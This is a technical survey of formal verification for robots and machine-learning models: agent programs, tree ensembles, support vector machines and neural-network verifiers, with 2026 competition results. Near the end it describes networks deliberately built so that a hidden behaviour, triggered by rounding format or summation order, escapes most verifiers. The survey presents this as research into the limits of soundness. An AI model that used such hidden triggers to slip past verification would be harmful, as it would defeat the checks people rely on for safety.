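Probabilistic model checking suits robots that share a space with people. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) applies it to a household robot that has to serve an unpredictable person, avoid collisions and recharge in time. The aim is to determine how quickly the robot can do this at a given speed limit and how much energy it must keep in reserve. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes using the method during operation too, so that a control program can compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing one. Engineers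 also apply the method to learned policies, where the transitions depend on a trained controller.

### Proving why a program acted

For some programs, engineers can prove why the program acts as well as what it does. An agent program stores explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. A goal is a condition that the program tries to bring about, and a plan lists the actions to take when certain beliefs and goals are present. Once the program has selected a plan for a goal, it has an intention.

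Because these entries are part of the program's state, a property can refer to them. For a reactor controlled by an agent program, one could require:

□(the program shuts the reactor down → it believes that the reactor is overheating)

A program might shut the reactor down at the right moment because it has a goal of saving coolant. It would pass a check of its actions in that situation but break a property that requires it to act for the right reason. The error could matter in another situation, where saving coolant and preventing damage require different actions. Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to verify in such decisions is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. For their cruise control program, they proved that the car accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance.

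Agent Java PathFinder checks the program itself rather than a simplified model. It runs the code, returns to each point where something else could have happened, and tries the alternative. Whenever the program acts, the checker tries every combination of sensor reports the engineers have allowed.

In their largest example, an agent program steers a satellite to its place in a formation and switches to a second fuel line if the first one breaks. The team had already tested the software in simulation and on physical hardware before they verified it:

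| Property | Possible faults | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed and repairs work, it eventually believes the same | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

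Verification exposed errors that testing had missed. For instance, the program had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair, or for a fault reported after the program had abandoned the manoeuvre. The team added the missing plans.

This approach is slow. The checker covered fewer than four states per second in the longest run, whereas SPIN covered about 5,000 per second even in the slowest runs of the Care-O-bot study. The computers and programs differed, but executing real code probably accounts for most of the gap. When the team tried to allow for repairs to all three thrusters, the problem became too large to set up in reasonable time.

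More recent work applies this approach to small programs with a narrow safety task. *Safe-ROS* uses an agent program as a robot's safety function and checks it against formal safety requirements with the same tool. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, with a safety system physically separate from the main controller. This seems the most practical use of the method, because a program that only recognises and responds to danger needs far fewer beliefs and plans than one that runs the whole mission.

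### Rules that pass and are still wrong

A proof about a program's beliefs does not show that those beliefs are true. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. They proved from the program alone that the robot either believes it has seen the person or eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. Engineers can combine such a proof with evidence about the sensors, which has to be gathered separately.

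The repaired shutdown program has a more serious problem. If the sensor sends one high reading and then fails permanently, the program stays in alarm mode while the reactor overheats. It still satisfies its property, because a second high reading never arrives. The requirement was incomplete, and no verifier could have detected that from the requirement alone. The engineers need another rule, such as shutting down after three missing readings in a row, and a corresponding property. Similarly, a proof that a triage system like DAISY applies its clinicians' rules correctly would not show that the rules are medically right.

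The Care-O-bot's medicine property is also weaker than the requirement, which was that the robot should remind the person to take the medicine. The formula only requires the robot to register that the medicine is due. According to the priorities that Dixon and colleagues list, an open fridge door can even interrupt the reminder.

People who know the application are the most likely to notice such gaps, but few of them can read temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that these people can compare them with what the system is supposed to do. A nurse who read "at 5 p.m., the robot will eventually register that the medicine is due" might well notice that this doesn't guarantee the robot will tell the patient.

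## Decision trees and support vector machines: checking regions of the input

An algorithm can learn from the operators' records which combinations of moderate temperature and high pressure are dangerous. If it produces a decision tree, the result is still a set of if-then rules. A tree is simpler to verify than the shutdown program with its three modes, because it has no memory. The same readings always lead to the same decision, so a verifier needs to examine only inputs, not sequences of events.

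### One tree

Suppose that the learned tree tests whether t is below 0.81 and, if so, whether p is above 0.6. These tests cut the square of t and p into three boxes:

| Box | Output |
|---|---|
| t ≥ 0.81 | Shut down |
| t < 0.81 and p > 0.6 | Shut down |
| t < 0.81 and p ≤ 0.6 | Keep running |

To check the shutdown rule, the verifier tests whether any box with the output "keep running" overlaps the region t ≥ 0.8. The last box overlaps it between t = 0.80 and t = 0.81, so t = 0.805 and p = 0.3 is a counterexample. An algorithm could easily choose a threshold of 0.81 if the records contain no readings between 0.80 and 0.82. If the engineer changes the threshold to 0.80, the rule holds.

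This check is sound and complete, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of boxes. It finds even a tiny faulty square that lies between the points of a test grid, because the tree would need a separate box for that square. For monotonicity, the verifier compares boxes in pairs, and a tree with 64 leaves (the ends of its paths) has only 2,016 pairs.

### Many trees

A single tree is often not accurate enough, so practitioners combine many into an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages their outputs. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) points out that a verifier can treat both kinds almost identically, since the finished model sums one leaf value from every tree.

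Suppose that the shutdown function consists of two trees. Tree A adds 0.6 if t ≥ 0.7 and −0.4 otherwise. Tree B adds 0.3 if p ≥ 0.5 and −0.2 otherwise. A positive sum means "shut down":

| | p < 0.5 | p ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| t < 0.7 | −0.6, keep running | −0.1, keep running |
| t ≥ 0.7 | 0.4, shut down | 0.9, shut down |

Wherever t ≥ 0.8, tree A adds 0.6 and tree B adds at least −0.2. The smallest possible sum is 0.4, so the rule holds.

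Two trees with two leaves each give four leaf combinations, but 100 trees with 64 leaves each give 64¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Probably no shortcut works for every ensemble. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that even checking local robustness is NP-hard for tree ensembles, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

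Most combinations are impossible. For example, no input can satisfy both t < 0.7 in tree A and t ≥ 0.9 in a third tree. The 100 trees contain at most 6,300 thresholds, and if these all concern t and p, they cut the square into at most 3,151 × 3,151 boxes. A computer can check those boxes, about 10 million, one by one. The same thresholds spread over ten inputs could create about 10²⁸ boxes, so the number of inputs matters at least as much as the number of trees.

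Verifiers have several ways to exploit this:

- **Discarding contradictions.** VoTE, the tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, goes through the trees one after another and narrows the box at each test. When the box becomes empty, the tool drops every combination that begins in the same way.
- **Abstraction.** The verifier adds up the smallest output of each tree, as in the example above. For 100 trees, it looks at 6,400 leaves instead of 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. This is sound but incomplete. Suppose that tree C adds −0.5 if p ≥ 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The bound for t ≥ 0.8 drops to 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, although the true minimum is still 0.4, because trees B and C never give their lowest outputs at the same pressure.
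- **Solvers.** Engineers translate the trees and the opposite of the rule into one logical formula. A general-purpose solver then finds an input that satisfies it, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Rounding can undermine all of them. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.8 is about 0.800000012, so a verifier that calculates more precisely than the model may put a reading of exactly 0.8 on the wrong side of a threshold. VoTE therefore uses the same number format as the model and adds up the trees' outputs in the same way.

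### From 25 trees to 800

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on ensembles that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The models had six inputs, 20 or 25 trees and depths of 5 to 20, where depth is the maximum number of tests on a path. For each of 3,000 test situations, the tool checked whether the prediction was right and stayed right when every input changed by up to 0.05, on scales normalized to a range of 1 or 2. These are some of the results:

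| Model | Accuracy | Correct and robust | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted, 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
| Boosted, 25 trees, depth 10 | 95.7% | 34.0% | 69 s |
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
| Same forest, trained on noisy data as well | 93.7% | 32.7% | 53,387 s |

Training on the noisy data made the last model slightly more robust but 21 times slower to verify, apparently because its trees had fewer short branches. Improving a model can therefore make it harder to verify.

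The pair also verified that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1. Abstraction proved this for the forests in a fraction of a second. Its bounds were too loose for the boosted trees, and the exact search took up to 2 hours and 26 minutes.

The exact search scaled poorly to images. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, VoTE could check robustness only by changing the brightness of one 5 × 5 window at a time. The researchers also tried to list all the boxes of an ensemble with just five trees, but gave up after 72 hours. Different trees tested mostly different pixels, so few combinations of their branches contradicted each other and could be ruled out.

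A follow-up paper, *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021), showed how engineers can add their own requirements without changing the search. The search is also well suited to running on many processors at once. However, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size. It also reports that boosted trees were faster to verify than forests, but the models differed in size. The VoTE results are better evidence that boosted trees are faster to verify, because they include boosted models and forests with the same depth and number of trees.

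The newest tools handle larger models and properties that compare two inputs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) study whether changing only certain features of an input can alter the output by more than a set amount. Earlier tools look for one pair of inputs that shows such a change, and one of them, by Varshney and colleagues, scales to 800 trees. Naik and colleagues estimate how many regions of the input contain such a case, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a chosen confidence. This is much harder than finding one pair. Their tool solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees in at most half an hour each, while the next best solved 721. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

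Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, comes closest to the shutdown function. The model predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards an open edge such as a river bank. It has 100 boosted trees with 2,380 leaves in total and four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the edge, the slope and the strength of the shaking. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Kumar wrote four rules:

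- If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict sliding.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- If the edge is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity), the model must not predict sliding.
- The same must hold in the narrower case where the ground is also almost flat.

The model was right for 82.5% of the test sites but broke all four rules, and a solver found each counterexample within a second. For example, with groundwater at 5.001 metres, the model gave a 52% probability of sliding. Testing on recorded sites was very unlikely to reveal that the model broke the distance rule, because only four of the training sites met the rule's conditions.

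### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) does not cut the input into boxes. It stores some of its training examples, called support vectors, and compares each new input x with them:

g(x) = w₁k(x₁, x) + … + wₙk(xₙ, x) − b

The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. In the shutdown function, dangerous examples have positive weights and harmless ones have negative weights, and a positive g means "shut down". A common kernel is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the inputs and γ determines how quickly the similarity falls as d grows.

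A verifier can bound the values of a smooth function, although it cannot list them all. Suppose the SVM has a dangerous example at t = 0.9 and p = 0.5 and a harmless one at t = 0.3 and p = 0.5, with weights 1 and −1, b = 0 and γ = 4. Where t ≥ 0.8, d² is at most 0.26 for the dangerous example, so its kernel value is at least 0.3535. For the harmless example, d² is at least 0.25, so its kernel value is at most 0.3679. The lower bound on g is therefore −0.0144, which does not prove the rule.

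The rule nevertheless holds, because every point with t above 0.6 is closer to the dangerous example. The bound is too low because it combines an extreme pressure for one example with p = 0.5 for the other. If the verifier splits the range of p into quarters and computes a bound for each quarter, the lowest bound rises to 0.067, which proves the rule.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, solve the same problem by tracking which terms depend on the same input. For instance, they write t as 0.9 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1, and use the same e throughout the calculation so that its effects can partly cancel. In their example with four support vectors, simple bounds put the result between −9.2 and 12.7, while the improved bounds put it between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the decision never changes.

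The tool needed at most half a second per image of a handwritten digit. In a comparison on 100 images, it proved an SVM robust on all of them when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 3% of the full range. Another verifier proved two neural networks robust on only about 10% and 80% of the images. That verifier may have failed to prove robustness that the networks had, so the results don't show that the SVM was so much more robust.

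With a linear kernel and two possible decisions, the method is also complete. The extreme values then lie at corners of the region, and a failed proof directly provides a counterexample. With more than two classes, an SVM usually takes a vote among several two-class decisions, and the verifier does not track which votes can occur together.

SVMs have received far less attention than trees or neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports no verification method for them other than Ranzato and Zanella's. Alberti and colleagues have since translated SVMs into the same kind of formula used for neural networks, so neural network verifiers can check them.

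### Choosing a model because its property can be proven

Developers can also choose or train a model so that a property is easy to prove. For example, an algorithm that builds boosted trees can enforce monotonicity by rejecting every split that would make the output fall as a chosen input rises. If no tree's output falls as that input rises, neither does their sum, so the ensemble is monotonic in that input by construction.

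Kumar retrained the earthquake model in this way and then verified the new model, which guards against errors in the training software. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole ensemble. The separate checks are sound but incomplete, since the sum of the trees may be monotonic even if one tree is not.

For the shutdown function, this nearly settles the matter, because only the single test at t = 0.8 and p = 0 remains. But training for monotonicity does not ensure that the test passes, as Kumar's results illustrate. They include explainable boosting machines, which add up one learned curve per input and a table for some pairs of inputs:

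| Model | Test accuracy | Rules proven |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, monotonic in three inputs | 69.3% | Shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | None |
| Same, monotonic in shaking | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Same, monotonic in all four inputs | 67.2% | All except groundwater |

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an input's effect but not the level at which the decision changes. The last model still predicted sliding with groundwater at 5.003 metres. Kumar calls the margin thin because the predicted probability was 50.3%, but a solver returns any counterexample, not necessarily the worst. In a model that is monotonic in all four inputs, steeper ground and stronger shaking can raise this probability but not lower it.

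The drop in accuracy of about 13 percentage points is large, especially since a model that never predicts sliding would be right at about 58% of the sites. The constraints may reduce accuracy less in actual use. The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training data, so learning a pattern peculiar to Christchurch improves the test score even if that pattern would lead to wrong predictions in the next earthquake. Only data from other earthquakes could show whether the drop would be smaller.

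Other restrictions have much smaller drawbacks. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced "verifiable learning", training only models that are easy to verify. The method keeps different trees' thresholds on the same input apart by more than twice the largest change that the model must withstand. If readings may change by 0.05, two trees may test t at 0.70 and 0.82, because no reading is within 0.05 of both thresholds. The verifier can then analyze each tree separately and combine the results, without searching through all the combinations.

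Calzavara and colleagues extended this to boosted trees. When every input could change independently, accuracy stayed the same on all three datasets. With limits on the total change or on the number of changed inputs, it fell by at most 3 percentage points. For 500 images of clothing, verification took as little as 4 seconds, while an existing tool took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On handwritten digits, however, the existing tool was sometimes as fast or faster.

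These datasets had 254 or 784 inputs, which makes thresholds easy to keep apart. In the shutdown function, at most ten trees could test the temperature if readings may change by 0.05. The restriction also helps only with local robustness, so monotonic trees suit the reactor better.

Verifiability is a weaker reason to prefer trees to neural networks than it was in 2019, at least for small models, because verifiers now solve the whole ACAS Xu benchmark. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls "verifiability by design". Trees still have an advantage for monotonicity, which developers can impose with a standard training option and check tree by tree in less than a second.

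## Neural networks: solvers and bounds on the output

The output of a decision tree is constant within each box, so a verifier can check the boxes one by one. The output of a neural network can change everywhere. In the most common type of network, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). If z is above 0, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the whole network is one linear formula.

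Suppose that training has produced this small network for the shutdown function, where a positive y means "shut down":

h₁ = ReLU(t − p)

h₂ = ReLU(p − t)

h₃ = ReLU(p)

y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

The verifier has to show that y is positive for every t from 0.8 to 1 and every p from 0 to 1. It can use a solver to search for a counterexample, or calculate bounds that the output cannot cross. The leading tools combine both methods.

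### Encoding the network for a solver

As with tree ensembles, the engineer gives the solver the model and the opposite of the rule as constraints, and any solution is a counterexample. For h₁, the constraint is:

either t − p ≥ 0 and h₁ = t − p, or t − p ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0

The other two neurons get constraints of the same form. The engineer then adds the formula for y, the limits on t and p, and y ≤ 0, the opposite of the property.

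The problem is difficult because each neuron can be in either of two states. Once the solver has chosen a state for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, and computers can solve those efficiently. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 combinations of states. Since p is never negative here, h₃ always equals p, which leaves four. In each of these, y equals t − 0.5, which is at least 0.3, so it contradicts y ≤ 0. But a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a useful solver has to rule out most of them without checking them individually.

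Some solvers express the choice as a number. If z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, they add a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

When s = 1, these constraints force h = z, and when s = 0, they force h = 0. The problem is a mixed-integer program because s must be a whole number while the other variables need not be.

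### Why no known method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of other hard problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

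The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the inputs A, B and C can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) then computes "A or B or C", giving 1 if at least one input is true and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the results for many such conditions, and the total equals the number of conditions only if the inputs satisfy them all. Finding an input that produces this total solves the puzzle.

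*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) finds and repairs errors in this proof. One error was that the network component meant to exclude inputs such as 0.3, which are neither true nor false, did not exclude them. The replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The paper also shows that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single layer of neurons and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends part of the result from ReLU to all functions made of straight pieces.

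More usefully for engineers, verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is limited, however many inputs the network has. With k neurons, a solver has to run at most 2ᵏ linear programs. Neurons that cannot switch within the region, like h₃, do not count towards k. A large network may therefore be easier to verify over a small region, where few neurons can switch, than a much smaller network over a large region.

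NP-completeness describes the worst case, so some instances can still be solved in practice. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 neural network verification competition included 100 networks built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and that four tools solved all of them.

### Bounds on the output

Abstract interpretation pushes a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, without choosing between neuron states. At each step, it replaces the set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. The final set includes every output the network can produce from those inputs, but may also include outputs the network never produces.

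The simplest version keeps an interval for each value. In the example, t − p lies between −0.2 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2, and h₃ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output is:

y ≥ 0 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.7

This bound neither proves the rule nor provides a counterexample. It is so low because the calculation does not account for all three neurons receiving the same pressure. The calculation combines h₂ = 0.2, which requires p = 1, with h₃ = 0, which requires p = 0.

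More precise methods keep track of such connections. Zonotopes do so with shared unknowns, as in Ranzato and Zanella's method for support vector machines. Another option is to enclose each neuron between two straight lines. For any slope a from 0 to 1, ReLU(z) is never below a·z. It is also never above the line that joins its values at the two ends of the range, which for h₂ is (p − t + 1)/6. Replacing h₁ with its lower line and h₂ with its upper line gives:

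y ≥ a(t − p) − (p − t + 1)/6 + p − 0.5

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum is at a corner of the region. With a = 0 the minimum is −0.53, which is still too low to prove the rule. With a = 1 it is 0.1, which proves the rule, and the best choice, a = 5/6, raises it to 0.133. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

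The true minimum of y is 0.3, so even the best of these lower bounds is too low. If the engineers wanted a safety margin and required y ≥ 0.2, the network would meet the requirement, but this calculation could not prove it.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into smaller ones. Branch and bound repeats three steps:

1. Calculate a lower bound on y for the region. If it is high enough, the region is finished.
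2. Otherwise, try some inputs from the region. If one of them breaks the property, report it as a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the region and start again with each part.

The example splits naturally at t = p, where h₁ and h₂ switch. If t ≥ p, then h₁ = t − p and h₂ = 0, so y = (t − p) + p − 0.5 = t − 0.5. If t ≤ p, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = p − t, so y = −(p − t) + p − 0.5 = t − 0.5. In both cases y is at least 0.3, which proves both the rule and the stricter requirement.

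The verifier can also split the range of an input. If it cuts the pressure range into quarters, even plain intervals give y ≥ 0.05 in each quarter. This works well for a few inputs, but cutting ten inputs into quarters makes about a million regions. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so the method is complete given enough time.

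*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) shows that earlier verification methods, including solver-based ones, are special cases of branch and bound. They differ in how they calculate bounds and where they split.

The example also shows that a complicated network may compute a simple function. For every allowed input, y equals t − 0.5, which a designer could have written without any ReLU. One benchmark in the competition contains networks that were rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing the same function. A minimal tool that calculates bounds without splitting solved 43% of the 120 problems in this benchmark, while the two leading tools solved all of them.

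The small network's output also does not depend on the pressure. The network satisfies the shutdown rule and keeps the reactor running when t and p are both below 0.3, but it cannot detect the dangerous combinations below t = 0.8 for which the operators wanted AI. No verifier will report this flaw, because the specification does not cover those combinations.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

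Before 2017, dedicated tools could only verify networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues raised the limit to 300 with their solver Reluplex, which they applied to prototypes of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

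Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with provisional values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats a neuron's sum z and its output h as separate variables, which may temporarily violate h = max(0, z). It repairs these violations too, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Often, the solver had to split on only about 10% of the neurons before the bounds fixed the states of all the others.

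In a comparison on eight simple problems with a limit of four hours, Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex solved all eight, none taking longer than 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers managed three. The team then checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 h for the proofs |
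| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 h |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 per rule | 84 proofs | 11 h |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 h |

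The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, so the property was too strict. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. It had also shown up in simulations, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

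The team also measured how the size of the region affects proof time. For one input, proving that the advice stays the same took 6 seconds when each of its values could change by up to 0.01, and more than four hours when each could change by up to 0.1, because a larger region lets more neurons switch.

Current tools solve all ten properties, including the cases where Reluplex timed out. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the problems, though it also had a graphics processor. None of these proofs shows that two aircraft stay apart when one follows a series of advisories, which is a property of the flight over time.

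### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Eleven teams took part in the 2026 competition, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage slightly overstates its performance, because almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small sentence classifiers. Without that benchmark, it solved 91%.

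The minimal tool that does not split solved 46% using bounds alone. Branch and bound solves much of the rest.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. These are some of the winner's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Predictions for power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
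| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The winner proved every property of the largest network, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The drone controller is tiny, but its properties cover large regions of inputs rather than only those close to one image. Only two tools solved all its problems, and no other tool solved more than 11%.

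Local robustness for image recognition remains hard and accounts for 206 of the winner's 209 unsolved problems, including 77 on vision transformers. These networks multiply computed values together and use other curved functions that straight lines approximate poorly. No tool produced a proof for the traffic sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and all 36 solved problems were counterexamples.

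The percentages for images understate what the tools can do on ordinary photographs, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. A test on complete sets of images gives a better picture. Before selecting the competition's difficult image problems, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for the six classifiers trained for provable robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Only 5% timed out. But for one network the share was 14%, and this affects what developers can conclude:

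| Classifier | Correct | Correct and provably robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network looks less robust, but timeouts count as failures. If it is in fact robust on most of the undecided images, it could be the better network on both measures. A developer who has to demonstrate robustness would still choose the narrower one, because the verifier can prove it robust on more images.

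### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complex program and may contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Agate gave 955, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it produced. These totals combine invalid counterexamples with false "holds" answers, although an invalid counterexample is far less serious for safety, since anyone can run the network on the input and see that it does not break the property.

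Some tools also report "holds" without a proof. SobolBox samples the inputs and looks for extreme outputs near the most promising samples. Its developer calls the positive results "high-confidence but unsound". When a network is too large, NNV can switch to a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer who wants to use a result as evidence for a safety function therefore needs to know which method and settings produced it.

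Such errors could easily go unnoticed in the vision transformer benchmark. Its designers, the team behind α,β-CROWN, had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "holds" might get a perfect score. A tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the winner, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a good reason to doubt its 200 reported proofs.

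One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. Several groups are working on this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term requirement for the competition. Such proofs would also matter for tools that people did not write by hand, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck. Two researchers directed an AI coding agent, Claude Code, which did most of the work over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a wrong answer, but a competition record is weaker evidence than a checkable proof.

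### Why a proven network can fail when deployed

The methods above usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every step. The common 32-bit format holds 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded back to 2²⁴. Calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 in 32 bits but 1 in 64 bits.

The order of operations also affects the result. If the computer calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, the result is 1 in both formats. A graphics processor divides long sums among many parallel units, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. The order can also change from one run to the next.

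Rounding errors are not dangerous for the small shutdown network. It performs five additions and subtractions on numbers no larger than about 1, and each adds a rounding error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. The total error is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, a millionth of the proven margin of 0.3. Rounding becomes a problem when the margin is tiny or when very large numbers inside the network cancel each other out.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this. They took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the number format and determines whether a hidden part of the network switches on and changes the prediction. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64 bits but 0.11% in 32 bits.

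The output of other versions depends on the order of operations. One of them, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 98.11% of the images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but 0.11% of the same images when it received them one at a time.

The researchers then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have declared none of the images robust. These were the results:

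| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The hardest version adds 512 ones, then a huge number, and then subtracts the huge number. The result is usually 512, but if the huge number is added first, rounding removes the ones and the result is 0. The failure with the number format occurred in practice, but this one remained theoretical because none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tested used such an order.

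An attacker built these networks, and the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces similar ones. However, they indicate that "sound" in a verifier's description normally refers to the mathematical model. For safety software, this is a reason to control where a network comes from and keep its runtime environment fixed.

### Verifying the code itself

An alternative is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. General software verifiers can in principle do this, since they already reason about the number formats of ordinary code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer for each program, either from its construction or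 from trying all inputs.

On average, the verifiers reached a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of mathematical functions they might have lacked, such as the hyperbolic tangent, made little difference.

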